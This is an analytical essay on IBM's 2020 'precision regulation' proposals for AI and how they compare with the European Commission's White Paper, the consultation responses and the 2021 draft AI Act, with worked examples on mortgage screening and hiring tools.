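# IBM's response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

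## What IBM proposed in January 2020, before the White Paper

On 21 January 2020, four weeks before the European Commission published its White Paper and asked for comments on how the EU should regulate artificial intelligence, IBM set out its own proposal. It called for "precision regulation", in which the strictness of the rules depends on the risk of a particular use of AI and on the role of the company involved. A bank that lets software decide who gets a mortgage would have to do a lot to comply, while a warehouse that uses similar software to forecast deliveries would have to do very little. IBM also wanted governments and companies to develop technical standards together, with some legal protection for firms that followed them.

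IBM asked for rules on AI partly because of who buys its products. Business customers want to know that what they buy is legal, and IBM's privacy chief, Montgomery (2023), told the US Senate that businesses worldwide use the company's Watson tools. The motive was also partly defensive. Brody and Carville (2020) reported in *The next frontier in tech policy* that IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, thought that if companies refused all rules or waited, governments would eventually react to some scandal with "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". Padilla added that compliance with standards could become a selling point and might lower a company's legal liability. The rules mattered a good deal to IBM because its sales had fallen for five quarters in a row and it was depending on AI and cloud services for its future.

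In its *Digital Policy Agenda for Europe* (2024), IBM argued that lawmakers should distinguish companies that serve other businesses from companies that serve consumers. This argument is weak evidence of what IBM was thinking four years earlier, but the 2020 proposals would have had a similar effect, because they put many of the duties on the customer that runs an AI system.

### From expert group to law

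The Commission plans and proposes new EU laws, a power it calls the "right of initiative" in *Planning and proposing law*. It began its work on AI by appointing a group of outside experts in June 2018, and published the White Paper on 19 February 2020. A white paper has no legal force. It sets out the Commission's goals and options, and anyone with an interest can respond during a consultation. The Commission proposed the draft law on 21 April 2021. A draft then goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, and becomes law only when both agree on a joint text. They did so for the AI Act in 2024.

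EU Monitor, an information service on EU affairs, describes white papers as a stage at which outsiders can influence policy. It is probably easier to change what a law will cover before officials draft it than to amend the draft. IBM published its proposals even before the White Paper came out, when Bloomberg already had a leaked draft of it. In its press release, IBM noted that the new Commission planned to legislate on AI early in 2020.

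### IBM in Brussels

IBM made its proposals through the IBM Policy Lab, which CIO Dive described as a think tank within the company. The Lab started quietly in November 2019, according to VentureBeat. IBM formally launched it on 22 January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hosted a panel with the head of Siemens, a White House official and the secretary-general of the OECD. Rometty also told CNBC that IBM's position was that regulation should cover how people use AI, not the technology itself, PYMNTS reported. Google's chief executive had just called for AI regulation in a newspaper article, and Microsoft's president did so at Davos that week.

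The Lab had two co-directors, Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels. Leclerc had joined IBM's government affairs staff in 2015 and led its EU affairs team. He also chaired a policy committee at BSA, a trade association of software companies, and was a vice-chair of the digital economy committee at AmCham EU, which represents American business in Brussels. He had previously been a policy director at Digitaleurope, another technology association. His BSA and AmCham EU posts gave IBM a say in joint industry positions, so a similar argument from either association is not necessarily independent support for IBM's view.

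Before IBM had a detailed proposal on AI, its *Vision 2024* listed its priorities for the five-year term of the new European Commission and Parliament. They included precision regulation, as a way to "target negative practices and fix tangible problems". IBM, which had a stake in the matter as an American supplier, also urged the EU to choose technology partners by their record in Europe, regardless of where they had their headquarters.

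IBM also had a seat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission chose 52 members from nearly 500 applicants, including Francesca Rossi of IBM Research (European Commission, 2018). IBM later described itself, in a *Media Fact Sheet* (2021), as "one of the only global businesses" to advise the group. That description is a stretch, since VentureBeat's report on the appointments named Google, Bosch, BMW, Bayer, SAP and others alongside IBM. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, told Parliament (2022) that 23 of the group's final 50 members came from industry.

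In June 2019 the expert group recommended that the EU sort AI into risk classes and regulate each in proportion to its risk, according to Ní Cheallacháin's *An EU Approach to AI*. WiredGov quotes the group's warning against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and notes that the same report calls for new regulation elsewhere. In some places the group went further than IBM later would. Its recommendations included a ban on mass scoring of individuals and a precautionary approach to especially risky AI, according to ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat on the group. The risk-based idea was therefore circulating in Brussels more than six months before IBM's paper, and IBM had held one of about fifty seats on the group. Where later EU documents resemble IBM's paper, the expert group is at least as likely a source.

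### The January paper

IBM had already used the phrase "precision regulation" for harmful online content and for facial recognition. In *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*, Montgomery and Hagemann argued that it makes no sense to put a smartphone and a police body camera under the same rules. They opposed blanket bans but said mass surveillance and racial profiling should be off-limits.

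Hagemann and Leclerc (2020) extended the approach to AI in general in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of about three pages. They rested it on three pillars:

- Accountability in proportion to the risk of the application and to the role of the company that provides, develops or operates it.
- Transparency about where companies use AI, how they use it, and why it produces a given result.
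- Fairness and security, which companies confirm by testing for bias before they deploy a system and again during its use.

In the first pillar, "role" refers to the distinction between providers and owners. A provider contributes research, tools or programming interfaces. An owner trains, manages, controls or operates the model in commercial use. If a bank builds a mortgage-screening model with IBM's software, IBM is the provider and the bank is the owner. One company can be both. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is better able to prevent harm in a given context. The principle is sensible, but the support they cited for it is weak. They cited an OECD principle that governments should help trustworthy AI move from research to deployment, and read into it an "implicit recognition" that accountability differs between the stages, although the sentence they quoted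 does not mention accountability.

IBM wanted every provider and owner to carry out an initial risk assessment, which would determine how much a company had to do. The assessment would consider three main factors: the potential harm of the intended use, the degree of automation (including how far humans are involved), and whether the end-user relies substantially on the system. In the mortgage example, a wrongful refusal does serious harm. If the software rejects applicants with no human review, automation is high too. If it only gives a score to a loan officer who reads the whole file, both automation and reliance are lower, and the same model might fall into a lower category.

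Hagemann and Leclerc did not say how to weigh these factors against each other or where high risk begins. They gave no list of high-risk uses and left each company to make its own assessment. A company would therefore have considerable room to decide how strict its own obligations were. In the White Paper, the Commission instead defined high risk partly by economic sector.

Five duties for companies follow from the assessment:

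1. Name a lead AI ethics official. This person answers for internal guidance and compliance, for example through an ethics board that oversees risk assessments.
2. Match the scrutiny to the risk. A cursory appraisal is enough for some low-risk uses. High-risk uses call for a detailed assessment, with auditable records that the company keeps for a minimum period.
3. Disclose the AI. Companies make the purpose of a system clear to consumers and businesses, without having to reveal source code or trade secrets. Low-risk uses may need less disclosure.
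4. Explain the AI. A system whose decisions or recommendations could significantly affect individuals should be able to show how and why it reached them. Companies keep audit trails of their input and training data, and owners and operators provide documentation that the end-user can understand, including confidence measures and error analysis.
5. Test for bias. Providers and owners both test for fairness, robustness and security, before sale or deployment and afterwards. Owners also make sure that their use of the system complies with existing law, and for many uses they keep monitoring or retesting it.

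The owner has more of this responsibility than the provider, particularly after deployment. That is defensible, since the bank knows its applicants and IBM does not. It also suits IBM, because its customers would often be the owners.

IBM asked governments to do three things. The first was to use existing bodies, such as the European standards organisation CENELEC or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to bring interested parties together on definitions, benchmarks and standards. The second was to help pay for testbeds, controlled settings in which researchers, companies and affected communities evaluate AI together. The third was to encourage companies to adopt recognised standards and certification voluntarily, possibly by offering "liability safe harbor protections", which shield a company from some legal claims if it meets set conditions. The protection would vary with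 whether and how a company certified to global best practice.

The safe harbour is probably the most valuable item in the paper for IBM, but Hagemann and Leclerc gave it one sentence. They did not say which claims it would block or what would happen to someone harmed by a certified system.

### Binding duties and voluntary measures

It is hard to tell how much of this IBM wanted in law. Hagemann and Leclerc called the five duties "policy imperatives" and mostly wrote that companies "should" do things, wording that could fit either a statute or a code of conduct. The table gives the most natural reading of each measure.

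| Measure | How IBM's paper puts it | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "Requiring disclosure" as the default expectation | Legal duty, lighter for low-risk uses |
| Risk assessment | Companies "should conduct" one, with auditable records for high-risk uses | Probably a legal duty, though with no named inspector |
| Explanation | Systems with significant effects on people "should be able to explain" results | Probably a legal duty |
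| Ethics official | Companies "should designate" one, in a market that favours the practice | Unclear |
| Testing for bias | Incentives and standards, without new AI-specific requirements | Voluntary, beyond what existing law demands |
| Certification | Companies "voluntarily embrace" it | Voluntary, with liability protection as a possible reward |
| Anti-discrimination law | Continues to apply when a decision involves AI | Already binding |

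Hagemann and Leclerc made testing one of the three pillars and one of the five duties, but they did not ask for a testing law, as the heading "Test your AI for bias" might suggest. They wrote that governments could encourage good testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", through agreed definitions, best practices and global standards.

IBM's press release of 22 January 2020 announced the same five duties, and its full text is firmer on this point. IBM wrote that for higher-risk uses, "co-regulation" should reinforce the duty to test, with companies running the tests and governments carrying out spot checks. Spot checks need an authority with the power to make them, but the paper provides for none and does not mention fines or official approval before a product goes on sale. Montgomery and Hagemann had been tougher on facial recognition,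 where they wanted companies that ignored limits such as consent rules to face "the full force of regulatory enforcement".

### The Morning Consult survey

IBM backed its proposals with an opinion poll it had paid for. In the poll, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation of technology, while fewer than 10% in either region favoured "broad regulation". The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 3,259 adults online between 8 and 13 January 2020 in the United States and six European countries, including the United Kingdom, which was then still an EU member.

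Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020) includes the wording of the question, which changes what the headline means. Respondents could choose precision regulation, which "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology", or broad regulation, which "bans the use of the entire technology". The only other answer was "don't know/not sure", which 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans picked.

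The result is decent evidence that few people wanted to ban whole technologies. It is almost no evidence of whether they preferred IBM's plan to a stricter law, because respondents could not choose one, such as binding rules for all AI systems or a ban on a few uses combined with tough rules for the rest. The question was also about technology in general and did not mention AI. IBM's paper reported the percentages without the definitions, so its readers could not tell that "broad regulation" meant a total ban.

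Other questions in the poll were more informative, though they mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with sensible-sounding proposals when they aren't told of any. The poll found that 70% of Europeans and 60% of Americans supported regulating AI. Morning Consult also asked separately about versions of IBM's five duties. The least popular was designating an official for trustworthy AI, which 70% of Europeans and 57% of Americans supported. Testing for fairness, bias and security, before and after sale, had the support of 74% of Europeans and 65% of Americans. Morning Consult had described this testing to respondents as a proposal "to regulate artificial intelligence", and IBM cited the support for such regulations on the same page where it argued that testing needed no new AI-specific requirements.

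## The White Paper and the 2020 consultation

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), like the paper IBM had published four weeks earlier, proposes stricter rules where the risk is greater. The two papers differ on how to tell which uses are risky and on who checks the result. The Commission wanted to set more in law on both points than IBM did.

The Commission thought existing EU law left gaps. General product safety law covers products, not services, so an AI-based health or financial service could fall outside it. It also focuses on risks present when a product goes on sale, but updates and machine learning can change software afterwards. Because it is often hard to see how an AI system reached a result, a person harmed by one may struggle to prove that anyone broke the law. The Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

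### Which uses would be high-risk

The Commission proposed a two-part test, and an application had to meet both parts. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would contain a complete list of these sectors, with periodic reviews. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.

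The second part concerned how the AI was used. Healthcare might be on the list, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation. The Commission suggested judging a use by whether it changes the legal rights of a person or company (or has a similarly significant effect), whether it could cause injury, death or major damage, and whether people can reasonably avoid its effects.

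The White Paper proposed treating some uses of AI as high-risk in any sector. These included recruitment, other situations that affect workers' rights, and intrusive surveillance such as remote biometric identification. Remote biometric identification means continuously identifying many people at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission distinguished this from authentication, where a system confirms that one person is who they claim to be, as at an automated passport gate. It gave these high-risk uses as examples and left room to add uses that affect consumer rights.

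The test gives an odd result for a bank that screens mortgage applicants with AI. The Commission did not include finance among the sectors it named. If the final list had also left it out, the new requirements would not have applied to the bank's software, however much harm a wrongful refusal did, unless the Commission had made a further exception. Officials may have meant to cover such cases, since one of their examples of human oversight involves a refused credit card application. A sector list makes coverage depend on a decision about whole industries, which seems to me a poor proxy for harm. But it is predictable, because a company in an unlisted sector would usually know without any analysis that the requirements did not apply to it.

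### What high-risk systems would have to do

The European Commission listed six kinds of requirement:

- Training data broad enough to cover dangerous situations, and representative enough (for example by gender and ethnicity) to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- Records of how developers chose the data and how they built and tested the system. In some cases they would have to keep the data too.
- Information for deployers about a system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy. Separately, citizens should know when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious.
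- Robustness and accuracy, including reproducible results and resistance to attack.
- Human oversight, which could mean anything from a person approving each decision before it takes effect to a stop button in a driverless car.
- Specific rules for remote biometric identification. The Commission left these open and announced a public debate on which circumstances, if any, could justify its use in public places.

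The White Paper proposed assigning each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. The developer would often be responsible for problems during development, and the deployer for problems in use. This is very close to IBM's principle for dividing responsibility between providers and owners. The requirements would also apply to companies from outside the EU that offer AI products or services in the EU.

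Before a high-risk system went on sale, it would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithm and the data sets used to develop it. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the company might have to retrain the system in the EU. Systems that continue to learn might need repeated assessments. The Commission suggested that bodies designated by member states could carry out the assessments, and national authorities would monitor compliance afterwards.

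All other AI systems would remain subject to existing law. Their suppliers could also join a voluntary labelling scheme, in which a company that accepts either the high-risk requirements or a similar set receives a quality label. The requirements would bind any company that used the label.

### How IBM's test differed

Hagemann and Leclerc had proposed no list of sectors. The table sets their January scheme beside the Commission's.

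| | IBM's January paper | The White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the sector | None | Must be on a list, with some exceptions |
| What matters about the use | Potential harm, degree of automation, how far the end-user relies on the system | Likely effects on people and companies |
| Who classifies a system | The company, through its own assessment | The law names sectors and exceptions; the Commission did not settle who judges the use |
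| Human review | Can lower the risk category | A duty for high-risk systems |
| Checks before sale | The company's own testing | Mandatory conformity assessment |
| Lower-risk systems | Initial risk assessment and some disclosure | Existing law and an optional label |

The two schemes differ most on human review. Under IBM's test, a loan officer's review could reduce the bank's duties, whereas the Commission's scheme would require human review if mortgage screening counted as high-risk. IBM's approach gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but it could also reduce the duties of a bank whose loan officer approves whatever the software suggests. The question about reliance should reveal this, but the bank would answer it itself.

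IBM's initial risk assessment would have applied to every provider and owner, while the Commission's new requirements would have covered fewer systems but imposed much more on each. IBM was therefore not simply asking for less regulation than the Commission. Its approach would also have covered the mortgage software without anyone having to decide whether to list finance as a high-risk sector.

IBM and the Commission were further apart on liability. IBM had suggested legal protection for companies that certified to recognised standards. The Commission asked whether national law should adapt the burden of proof to make it easier for victims of AI systems to win compensation. It also separated the question of who must comply from that of who pays for damage.

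### IBM's response to the Commission

The consultation opened on 20 February 2020, and the Commission later extended the deadline from 19 May to 14 June. It then took comments until 10 September on an inception impact assessment, an early outline of the options for a law. The four options ranged from non-binding measures to a law with binding requirements, according to eucrim's *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*.

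Web searches did not find the text of IBM's submission to the consultation or any IBM comment on the inception impact assessment. The Commission published links to the consultation responses, so its archive may well include a copy of the submission.

The closest thing to a statement of what IBM asked for is in its submission on the 2021 draft, a year later. IBM (2021) wrote that it had supported classifying AI systems as high-risk using criteria that included the severity and likelihood of "certain serious harms to persons".

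This account only partly matches the January paper. Severity corresponds to the "potential harm" in the earlier test. Probability is new as an explicit criterion, although automation and reliance could both affect how likely harm is. For example, if a person checks every result, fewer mistakes should get through. The phrase "certain serious harms" also suggests a narrower category than the January paper's, since it implies that some serious harms, which IBM did not specify, would not count.

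I would treat the 2021 statement as good evidence of IBM's general direction, but not of its wording in June 2020. IBM did not say when or where it had supported these criteria, and its footnote on past contributions to AI policy leads to the January paper rather than a consultation response. IBM was also asking for changes to a draft law then, so it had an interest in presenting its position as consistent. The statement also misdates the White Paper to 2019.

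IBM praised the "continuity and coherence" between the White Paper and the draft, which suggests it had no fundamental disagreement with the White Paper. It probably did disagree about recruitment, because in 2021 it objected to classing all employment uses as high-risk, and the White Paper had already proposed much the same thing.

Trade association papers cannot replace IBM's missing submission, because an association's position has to suit many companies and does not show what IBM itself asked for. This applies even to AmCham EU and BSA, where IBM's Jean-Marc Leclerc held posts. AmCham EU answered the questionnaire on the closing day, as its *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records. It also filed a *Supporting document to the consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which let its members give a more detailed view.

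### The other respondents

Most organisations accepted that AI needed some rules. They argued about how many systems the rules should cover, whether anyone should check those systems before sale, and whether some uses should be illegal.

BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, wanted wider coverage than the White Paper offered, because under the two-part test a harmful consumer service outside the listed sectors could avoid every new requirement. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted outright bans. European Business Review lists its targets as indiscriminate biometric surveillance, software that analyses emotions from faces, and AI systems at borders. Better documentation does not solve the problem for a group that considers a practice incompatible with basic rights.

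The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed conformity assessments. Google, in *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, praised the Commission's plans to build up European AI but preferred existing review procedures to new ones. IBM's January paper did not propose official approval before sale either, so its published position on this issue was closer to theirs than to the Commission's.

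Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith quote several other responses in *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023). Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation focused more on concerns than on opportunities. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage even when it is not at fault, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". Digitaleurope, Leclerc's former employer, wanted to avoid burdensome requirements for companies that sell worldwide.

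PICUM, which works on the rights of undocumented migrants, was worried about policing and immigration control. It rejected self-regulation and wanted a trusted outside body to judge whether companies complied. This objection applies directly to the weakest part of IBM's scheme, which would let a company largely decide for itself how risky its system was. A European trade union wanted to ban software that makes decisions about workers unless its decisions could be explained. IBM also wanted explanations for decisions that significantly affect people, but had not proposed banning systems that could not give them.

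Some European companies took positions similar to IBM's. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, de Laat (2021) examined the public statements of 24 companies that had adopted AI principles. Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms company, and Tieto, a Finnish software company, accepted the EU's risk-based approach but wanted it to define high risk more specifically and give more weight to a system's benefits. They also wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The German software company SAP had argued in 2018 that the EU needed no new AI law, and IBM's call for regulation was a real concession by comparison.

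### How the responses divided

According to the Commission's interim figures, reported by eucrim, 42.5% of respondents favoured limiting new rules to high-risk applications, while 30.6% were sceptical of such a limit. IBM's general approach therefore had more support than opposition, but not a majority. The figures do not show which definition of high risk respondents had in mind, and a respondent could support the limit while wanting a much longer list of high-risk uses than IBM would accept. On liability, 60.7% wanted to revise the EU's product liability law to cover risks from certain AI applications.

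Tallberg and colleagues looked more closely at how different kinds of organisation answered. They started with 1,216 responses and excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the 505 that remained, 201 came from companies and business associations, 52 of them in technology.

The questionnaire asked people to rate statements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the answers to six questions about possible harms, such as discrimination and threats to safety, to measure concern about AI. They averaged another six about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, to measure how strict the respondent wanted the law to be. They then used regression models to estimate the average for each type of organisation.

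| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted laxer rules. But they still scored a high 4.18 out of 5 on strictness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply opposed regulation. Technology firms scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap between businesses and other respondents was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

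These results are limited evidence about IBM's dispute with the Commission. The six questions on strictness measured how important respondents considered certain requirements. They did not cover how many systems should face those requirements or whether an outside body should check compliance before sale. A company could give human oversight a 5 and still want it to apply to very few products. It is also unclear whether IBM is in the sample, since an American company would qualify only if it gave a European location.

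The longer position papers show some overlap between the views of businesses and their critics. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) grouped 326 of the 440 papers by the themes they emphasised. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of the group most concerned with workable compliance and legal certainty, but the largest of the six groups, which focused on how to design and run the rules, mixed companies with universities, NGOs and public bodies. Lake's method was crude, using fixed word patterns that classified only about 9% of sentences, so the exact groups deserve little weight. The overlap between them is more believable, and IBM's January paper, which covered audit trails and standards, would have fitted well in the mixed group.

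### IBM's two positions on facial recognition

IBM's conduct changed most on facial recognition during this period. In November 2019, it argued for rules on particular uses and against blanket bans. De Laat quotes its warning that bans could cut people off from "many — and potentially life-saving — benefits". In June 2020, days before the consultation closed, IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business.

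That month, Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition software to police departments, while IBM stopped both selling and researching it, according to de Laat. IBM later described itself as the first global company to announce that it would no longer offer "general purpose facial recognition or analysis software".

IBM's two positions are consistent, because it had opposed a law that would stop everyone from using a technology, while its exit stopped only IBM from selling it. Its stated objections also remained tied to particular uses. In 2021 it still opposed mass surveillance and racial profiling, and it supported the draft law's bans on certain practices. IBM was closer to Access Now than the word "ban" suggests, because Access Now wanted to ban indiscriminate biometric surveillance, which is a use rather than a technology.

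The exit is somewhat inconsistent with IBM's reasoning, though. If lawmakers can tell harmless uses from dangerous ones, a supplier should be able to make a similar distinction among its customers. IBM could have refused to sell to the police and kept selling to others, roughly as Amazon and Microsoft did. Instead it dropped the whole product line, even for any customers who used it harmlessly.

One way to reconcile the two is to focus on the words "general purpose". A company that sells such software may have little control over how customers use it, so withdrawing it can be the only reliable safeguard. I find this fairly persuasive, but it counts against another part of IBM's case. The January paper put most of the responsibility after deployment on the owner, which works only if owners can be trusted to use the system properly or regulators can make them do so.

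Outside pressure probably also contributed to IBM's exit. De Laat attributes the decisions of all three companies mainly to years of campaigning by groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union, with support from AI researchers. Remote biometric identification was one of the few uses that the Commission wanted to treat as high-risk in every sector, and the exit meant that by the consultation deadline IBM could accept strict rules for it with much less harm to its own sales.

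## How the 2021 draft compares with IBM's proposals

In its draft AI Act of 21 April 2021, the Commission kept the power to decide which uses are high-risk, as it had proposed in the White Paper. But it dropped the list of sectors and let most suppliers of listed AI systems check their own compliance before sale. Both changes brought the draft much closer to IBM's proposals.

### What the Commission proposed

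The European Commission sorted uses of AI by risk, starting with practices it wanted to ban:

- Manipulating people through techniques they cannot consciously perceive, or by exploiting weaknesses that come from age or disability, where this is likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
- Scoring of people's trustworthiness by public authorities, where it leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting.
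- Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places. Exceptions covered the search for victims such as missing children, imminent threats to life, and suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority.

A system could count as high-risk in two ways. It could be part of the safety equipment of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as some medical devices. Or its use could appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. The bank's mortgage software, which the White Paper might not have covered, would therefore be high-risk. The Commission could later add uses within the eight areas if their risk was at least as great, in severity and probability, as that of uses already listed.

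Some other systems would only have to meet transparency duties. People would have to be told when they were dealing with a machine, unless it was obvious, and when a system was detecting their emotions. Anyone who published a deepfake, meaning realistic but artificial images, audio or video, would have to label it. For all other AI systems, the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

In the draft, the "provider" was the company that put a finished AI system on the market or into service under its own name. IBM had used the word for a supplier of tools, and the draft's provider could easily be the company IBM called the owner. The provider had most of the duties for high-risk systems, including documentation, quality management, registration in a public EU database and the conformity assessment. The "user", the organisation that operated the system, had to follow the instructions,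 monitor the results, keep logs and stop using the system if it appeared dangerous.

### Where the two agreed

| Issue | IBM in January 2020 | The 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers strict rules | Potential harm, degree of automation, reliance on the system | A use listed in Annex III, or a safety role in certain products |
| Who decides the risk level | The company | Lawmakers, with the Commission able to extend the list |
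| Who is responsible | Provider and owner, with more duties for the owner after deployment | Mainly the provider, with some duties for the user |
| Disclosure | The purpose of a system, with less detail for low-risk uses | Notices for a few kinds of system, and a public database of Annex III systems |
| Bias testing | Incentives and standards, without new AI-specific rules | A legal duty for high-risk systems |
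| Standards | Voluntary | Voluntary, but following harmonised standards gives a presumption of compliance |
| Liability protection | A possible safe harbour for companies that certify | None |
| Enforcement | Government spot checks, in the press release only | National authorities with powers to investigate, and fines |

The draft's biggest move towards IBM's position was on checks before sale. The White Paper had suggested that designated outside bodies could carry out these checks, whereas the draft would have providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, with remote biometric identification as the main exception. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the draft, justified this by pointing out that expertise in auditing AI was still scarce. Self-assessment followed by official supervision is also close to the "co-regulation" in IBM's January 2020 press release.

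A provider would not decide whether its system's use belonged on the list, but it would have some influence. The system's category depended on its intended purpose, which the provider stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

IBM had gone further than the Commission on explanations, asking for them wherever a system significantly affects people. The draft required high-risk systems to be clear enough for their users to interpret. In a mortgage decision, the user is the bank, so the draft gave a rejected applicant no similar explanation.

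The 2021 draft adopted none of IBM's proposals on liability. A company that followed harmonised standards could presume that it met the Act's requirements, but this would not protect it from a victim's claim for damages. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) left liability to a separate proposal, which the Commission planned for late 2021 or early 2022.

### A hiring tool under the three schemes

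Suppose an employer uses one AI tool to rank job applicants and another to schedule interviews with the people its recruiters have chosen.

Under IBM's risk test, the ranking tool would probably be high-risk. A low rank can keep someone from getting a job, and if recruiters read only the top 50 applications, nobody reviews the other 750. But an employer whose recruiters glance at every application could argue for a lower category, as the bank with a loan officer could. The scheduling tool would probably need only a cursory appraisal. It may run without human involvement, but an inconvenient interview time does little harm.

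The White Paper would have made the ranking tool high-risk in every sector. It is less clear whether the scheduling tool would also have been high-risk. A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *European Commission unveils bold European approach to AI regulation*, describes the relevant exception as "employment screening", which would exclude the scheduling tool, but the White Paper referred more broadly to recruitment. The Commission's example of a hospital appointment system does not resolve this, because it illustrated the two-part test, which did not apply to recruitment.

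The 2021 draft again clearly covers the ranking tool. Annex III, as quoted in *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (Regulating for Globalization, 2021), includes systems for recruitment or selection, "notably" for advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates. The supplier would have to examine the tool's training data for possible bias, test the tool before sale and design it so that a recruiter could override the ranking. If recruiters read all 800 applications, that would help the employer oversee the tool, but it would still be high-risk.

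It is still unclear whether the draft's recruitment category covers the interview scheduler, because "notably" introduces examples without limiting the category to them. A supplier could argue that arranging interviews does not select anyone, but a cautious lawyer might consider it part of recruitment and advise the supplier to comply anyway. If the scheduler is a chatbot, applicants would also have to know they were talking to a machine.

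### IBM's 2021 submission

IBM supported the draft's overall approach, all of its bans and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In its submission to the Commission, IBM also asked for a series of changes and proposed replacement wording for several of them.

IBM thought the definition of AI would cover a lot of ordinary software, such as satellite navigation. It proposed limiting the definition to software whose outputs "cannot be fully predicted by the natural person developing the system". The complaint was reasonable, and most of the 2020 consultation responses on this issue had also asked for a narrow and precise definition, according to the Commission's memorandum. But the proposed fix was poor, because it would have excluded software that follows fixed rules its programmers understand perfectly. A bank can use such software to turn down mortgage applicants, and a wrongful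 refusal does just as much harm. The European Commission noted in its impact assessment that most AI systems at the time were rule-based, so the gap would have been significant. The proposal also conflicted with IBM's central argument that the law should regulate uses rather than technology, because predictability is a property of the technology.

**Employment.** IBM objected that the draft classified "all HR applications as high-risk", which it said would stifle innovation and hinder improvements that could benefit workers as well as employers. It wanted the law to distinguish uses by their actual risk to fundamental rights. The scheduling tool suggests that IBM had a point, but IBM proposed no wording and named no use that should come off the list. It also overstated the problem somewhat, since Annex III named particular purposes, and software that checks payslips for mistakes would not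 obviously serve any of them. Regulating for Globalization took nearly the opposite view, that the high-risk label was appropriate but the draft did far too little to protect workers.

The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete". IBM called error-free data impossible, which is hard to dispute, since any large collection of CVs, for example, will contain mistakes. IBM suggested instead that data be "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards". This wording is too vague, because "industry standards" could mean formal standards or whatever most suppliers do. Even accurate data can be a problem, since an employer's hiring records can reflect years of discrimination. The draft dealt with that through a separate duty to examine data for bias, which IBM did not ask the Commission to remove.

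IBM also objected that a developer cannot guarantee that the people overseeing a system will "fully understand" it. This is true, but the draft asked for measures that would *enable* them to understand it, as appropriate to the circumstances, which is less demanding than IBM implied.

The draft allowed the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, where harmonised standards did not exist or were insufficient. IBM wanted the Commission to request a standard first, and to write its own rules only if the resulting standard was inadequate. This fits IBM's long-standing preference for standards that companies help to develop. However, IBM's wording did not cover cases where the requested standard was never produced.

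IBM asked for more than the 24 months that the draft allowed before the rules would apply. It pointed to the EU's experience with medical devices and argued that outside assessors needed time to hire and train staff, and that standards had to be ready. The staffing argument carries limited weight for the systems in Annex III, because most of them would not need an outside assessor. The argument about standards is better, because companies that assess their own systems also need standards to assess them against.

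IBM wanted the draft to drop national authorities' power to request a system's source code. It argued that disclosure was unnecessary for supervision, would endanger trade secrets and would conflict with good practice in international digital trade. Its 2020 paper had also ruled out revealing source code, but it was discussing disclosure to consumers and businesses. Confidential inspection by an authority poses a much smaller risk, and the Commission said in its memorandum that authorities would have binding duties of confidentiality. IBM did not explain how an authority should investigate a system if the documents and test results were not enough.

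IBM complained that enforcement by separate national authorities, with "no single point of contact", did not fit a law meant to harmonise rules across the EU. The draft did provide for one official contact point in each country. IBM presumably wanted one for the whole EU, but did not say so.

### General-purpose tools

IBM was most worried about products that customers use to build their own AI systems. Its example was Watson Studio, a workspace where data scientists build, run and monitor models. Customers could use it to build either a tool for ranking job applicants or one for forecasting deliveries.

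IBM's two main requests were to exclude general-purpose building blocks from the definition of an AI system and to add a clause to Article 28 stating that suppliers of software, tools, pre-trained models and data "should not be considered providers". IBM also wanted the article to make clear that a customer becomes the provider if it trains or modifies an existing system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

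The case for this is strong when the customer supplies the data. If an employer builds a ranking tool in Watson Studio from its own records, the employer knows which jobs it is filling, who applies and where the records came from, while IBM does not. To comply on the employer's behalf, IBM would have to anticipate every use a customer might think of.

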